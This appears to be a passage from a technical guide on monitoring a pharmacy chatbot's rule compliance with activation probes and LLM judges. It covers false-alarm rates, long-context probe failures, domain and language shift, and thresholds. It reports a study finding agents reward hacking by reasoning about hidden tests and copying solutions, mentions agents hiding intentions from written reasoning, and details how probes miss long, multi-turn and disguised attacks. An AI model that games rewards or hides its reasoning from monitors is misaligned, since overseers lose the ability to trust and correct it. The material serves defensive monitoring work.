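Two-stage screening saves little if the probe flags most of what it scores. This could happen where reward hacking is common, as in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, examined three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Typical signs were reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions.

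Even a perfect probe would have to send all those runs to the second stage, so it would save only 4% to 50% of the judge's cost. Goodfire considers a second model too slow and expensive to check agents at scale, and proposes acting directly on the probe's output. A developer could pause a training run during a hack, or find and fix the broken tasks that encourage hacking.

Goodfire built its direction from simple, artificial code examples, using difference of means. To check what the direction represents, it looked for the internet texts that activated the direction most. These included a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in real use, and another about a program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that language models monitoring the agents' written reasoning missed. Catching these cases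 is a better reason to use activations than cost alone, particularly if an agent learns to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning.

### Which option suits which deployer

Some methods require access to the model's activations. A pharmacy that rents its chatbot through a text interface cannot use an activation monitor, so it should put the dosing rule in the prompt and have a guard or judge check the replies. At 1,000 answers a day, the volume is low enough to check every one. If the pharmacy runs its own model, it could use a monitor, but at that volume it has little reason to prefer one unless the monitor catches violations that the judge misses.

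A monitor makes more sense for a company with millions of answers a day, a stable rule and at least a few dozen labelled violations. The company can screen every answer with a probe and send the suspicious ones to a larger model. For general harms such as hate speech, a ready-made guard model is the better second stage because its developer has already collected the training data.

Companies whose rules change every week, or differ from one customer to the next, should rely on prompts and on a judge that reasons before it answers. A fast monitor that ignores the wording of a rule would keep enforcing last week's version. Fine-tuning would be too slow to repeat for every rule change and makes more sense for behaviour that should stay the same for months.

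Mira's character is behaviour of that kind, but none of these comparisons tested a persona. The pharmacy could first describe her in the prompt, then have a judge check a sample of long conversations, where assigned characters tend to fade. If the prompt is not enough, the pharmacy could fine-tune the model on answers in her voice. A persona monitor would be worth building only if the pharmacy needed to notice lapses during a conversation and had too many conversations for a judge to follow.

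## Keeping the monitor reliable in deployment

Violations are usually very rare in traffic that is too heavy for a judge to read, so most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. A monitor can also become less accurate after launch if conversations grow longer than the test cases, move to new subjects or come from an updated model.

### When violations are rare

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a month and 1,000 of them break a rule. A monitor that catches 95% of violations raises 950 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 compliant conversations, it raises 9,990 false alarms, so only 8.7% of its alarms are correct. Precision is this share of correct alarms. If a fraction $\pi$ of conversations break the rule, and the monitor has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, then

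$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| False positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | 87,912 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.8% | 7,992 | 10.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90.5% |

GAVEL's 8.8% false positive rate is for UltraChat. On DialogueSum, another public collection of ordinary conversations, Rozenfeld and colleagues measured 0.8%. One likely reason for the difference is that UltraChat users often ask for a piece of writing, and four of GAVEL's nine rules apply only when the model is creating content. A false positive rate measured on other conversations is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a company's own.

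To be 95% confident that a monitor wrongly flags at most 0.01% of conversations, an operator must test the monitor on about 30,000 independent compliant conversations with no false alarms. For a limit of 5%, 59 conversations are enough. False alarms also add up across rules, so twenty monitors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of conversations could together wrongly flag up to 2%.

An operator who sees mostly false alarms can raise the alarm threshold and accept more missed violations, or have a second model check each alarm before a person does. If reviewers can't read everything, they should start with the most suspicious conversations.

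### Long conversations

Kramár and colleagues found a failure in their cyberattack probes that tests on short prompts would not have revealed. The probes score prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens at once. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests surrounded by whole code repositories.

A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of these long attacks. Suppose each token of a 200-token harmful request scores 5, and each of 900,000 tokens of ordinary code scores −1. The average is

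$$\frac{200 \times 5 + 900{,}000 \times (-1)}{900{,}200} = -0.9987.$$

The code alone would score −1, so the request barely changes the result. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. It can give suspicious tokens more weight, but the weights must add up to one, and hundreds of thousands of small weights can add up to more than a few hundred large ones.

Training on long prompts largely fixed the attention probe. However, the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the training hardware's memory, and the workarounds made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for fixes that needed only short training prompts. They changed how the probe combines its token scores, had a program search for better designs, passed uncertain cases to a language model, and trained each design many times and kept the best version.

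Changing the way the scores combine helped most with long prompts. The probe they selected takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the weight the probe gives it. In the example above, the harmful request now scores 5 however much code surrounds it.

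| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
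| Design found by automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 2.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets, including several not in the table. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

When a monitor keeps the highest score, every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. The linear probe that kept its highest running average caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. One probe that used its highest single-token score flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

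The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the best did about as well as the selected probe. The search used some long prompts to score the designs, so long attacks were a slightly easier test for them.

Passing the prompts that the probe could not classify confidently, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The margins of error were wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving in cost. Training each probe design from 100 random starting points and keeping the best result lowered the error by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The choice of design mattered more, as the best design had an error 3.9 points lower than the averaging linear probe.

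None of these remedies made the selected probe reliable on attacks that develop over several turns. It missed 26% of them, perhaps partly because the training set contained only 41 such attacks. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised, while Flash, used as a judge, missed 21%.

These probes score users' prompts, and the tests cover one subject, but any monitor that averages over a whole conversation can have the same problem with length. The pharmacy can check for it by placing the same dosing violation at the beginning, middle and end of conversations of different lengths. If the monitor catches fewer violations in longer conversations, the pharmacy should score shorter stretches of text and reset the threshold using long compliant conversations.

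### New subjects and old thresholds

Pharmacy customers may start asking about insurance or pet medicines, which the monitor's training examples never covered. The Internal Compliance Score's average AUROC was 0.849 when Sadhu and colleagues fitted the direction to each collection itself, but 0.728 on collections left out of the fitting. Scores on the left-out collections ranged from 0.549 on a legal collection to 0.917 on a medical one.

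The score transferred worst between compliance cases and general safety data, such as toxic or harmful prompts. A direction fitted only to compliance collections averaged 0.552 on the safety collections, and one fitted only to safety collections averaged 0.476 on the compliance collections. The safety direction scored about 0.3 on finance and law, so it usually ranked compliant cases there as more suspicious than violations. An operator can't assume that a monitor for harmful content will also detect violations of company rules.

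A monitor for several subjects needs examples from each. Sadhu and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.556 on the collection they had left out when they used ten labelled pairs in total from the pool of collections, and 0.707 when they used ten pairs from each collection in the pool.

A threshold set on one subject may not work on another, even if the direction does. Across the 20 regulatory domains, a direction fitted to one domain worked almost as well on the others. But a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in other domains, and at least 26% to 31% in about one in twenty domain pairs. When the threshold was meant to catch 95% of violations, the false positive rate averaged 27.7% within a domain and 34.7% across domains. In the worst 5% of domain pairs, it was at least 77% to 94%.

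The pharmacy's fourteen test answers show how the threshold can fail while AUROC stays the same. At a threshold of 1.0, the monitor caught all four violations and wrongly flagged one of the ten compliant answers. Suppose answers about pet medicines have the same pattern of scores, but every score is 0.6 lower. The order of the answers is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.90. But the compliant scores of 1.06, 1.3 and 1.5 become 0.46, 0.7 and 0.9, which are below the threshold, so the monitor wrongly flags three more answers and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 40%.

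Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't avoid this problem. Sadhu and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 2.3 percentage points within a domain and 15.6 across domains. An operator should therefore track the share of conversations flagged for each subject. A sudden difference between these shares is a reason to label some examples and set separate thresholds.

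### Changes in layout and language

A developer can make a monitor less reliable without changing the model, for example by rearranging the text around each answer. The Internal Compliance Score's AUROC stayed within 0.008 of 0.947 when Sadhu and colleagues paraphrased the instruction, cut it to one line and used the model's own chat format, but it fell sharply when they put the rule after the case. The pharmacy should therefore rerun its tests whenever it adds a closing disclaimer or changes its prompt template, because either may change which token the monitor scores.

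Some monitors also work in languages absent from their training examples. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained GAVEL's detectors on English texts and tested them on four kinds of misuse in other languages. GAVEL caught 95% to 97% of the Spanish violations and 86% to 98% of the Mandarin ones, compared with 86% to 100% in English. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations in each test.

The Assistant Axis did much worse across languages, as its English threshold would have treated typical answers in 30 other languages as drift. This is compatible with GAVEL's result because the two monitors measure different things. Since Spanish and Mandarin are common in training data, GAVEL's success with them is weak evidence about a language such as Swahili. The pharmacy should test its dosing monitor in each language its customers use, and set separate thresholds if compliant answers score differently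 across languages.

### After a model update

Fine-tuning changes the activations, so an operator should refit the monitor even if the chatbot's answers look the same. When Sadhu and colleagues refitted their direction with ten new pairs per model, the AUROC for each of the six fine-tuned versions stayed within 0.007 of the original model's.

They did not report how well the old directions worked on the fine-tuned models, so their results show that refitting works but not how much accuracy a company would lose by skipping it.

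Replacing the model with a different one is riskier. If the new model's activations have a different length, the program will probably fail with an obvious error. But Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, so the program could apply a Llama direction to Qwen without an error. The scores would look normal but mean very little, because separately trained models do not share a coordinate system. The program should store the exact model version with each direction and stop if the loaded model doesn't match it.

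Optimising a model against a monitor can destroy the monitor's signal, so Meek and colleagues kept theirs out of training. Operators should not use a monitor as a training target or as their only safeguard.

### An operating routine

Before launch, the pharmacy should set aside labelled conversations that it never uses to fit the direction or choose the layer. This test set should include long conversations, every language its customers use, and matched pairs for the dosing rule. The pharmacy should rerun the monitor on this set after every change to the model, prompt or template, and regularly add recent conversations so that the set continues to resemble real traffic.

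The pharmacy should set the monitor's threshold using its own traffic. This takes few labels because almost every conversation is compliant. If 0.1% of conversations contain a violation, those conversations can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of traffic that the monitor flags. A threshold that flags 0.5% of traffic would therefore have a false positive rate of about 0.4% to 0.5%. The pharmacy still needs labelled violations to measure how many the monitor catches.

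When the model changes, the pharmacy should refit the direction and reset the threshold before customers use the new version. It can then compare the two versions by running each model with its own monitor on the same held-out questions. It will have to label the new model's answers separately, since the new model may follow a rule on a question where the old one broke it.

People should also read a sample of conversations every week, because the number of alarms is a poor guide to the number of violations. In the service with a million conversations, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.2% would add about 2,000 alarms, and a tripling of violations would add about 1,900. Reading some of the flagged conversations is the simplest way to tell which has happened. Reviewers should judge them by the current rule, because a rule-blind monitor may not have done so.

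Missed violations are harder to find. The monitor in that service passes about 989,000 conversations, and 50 of them contain violations, or roughly one in 20,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would probably find none. Reading a larger share of the conversations that almost triggered an alarm, then correcting for the uneven sampling, is more efficient. For example, if reviewers read a tenth of that group and find three violations, the whole group probably contains about 30. This would not reveal violations with very low suspicion scores, so the pharmacy should also regularly run test conversations with known violations and have a judge read a large random sample.

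Finally, the program needs a fallback for cases in which the monitor is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $s$ is the suspicion score, the program decides as follows:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{raise an alarm} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

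A wider gap between the thresholds sends more cases to the language model, which costs more, and it still catches only errors with scores between the thresholds. The averaging probe gave long attacks almost the same score as harmless code, so most of them would have passed without a second check. The program should therefore also send the language model, regardless of score, any conversation that is longer than those in the held-out set or whose language or subject the set doesn't cover. If the language model is unavailable or gives no clear answer, Mira can refer the customer to a pharmacist.
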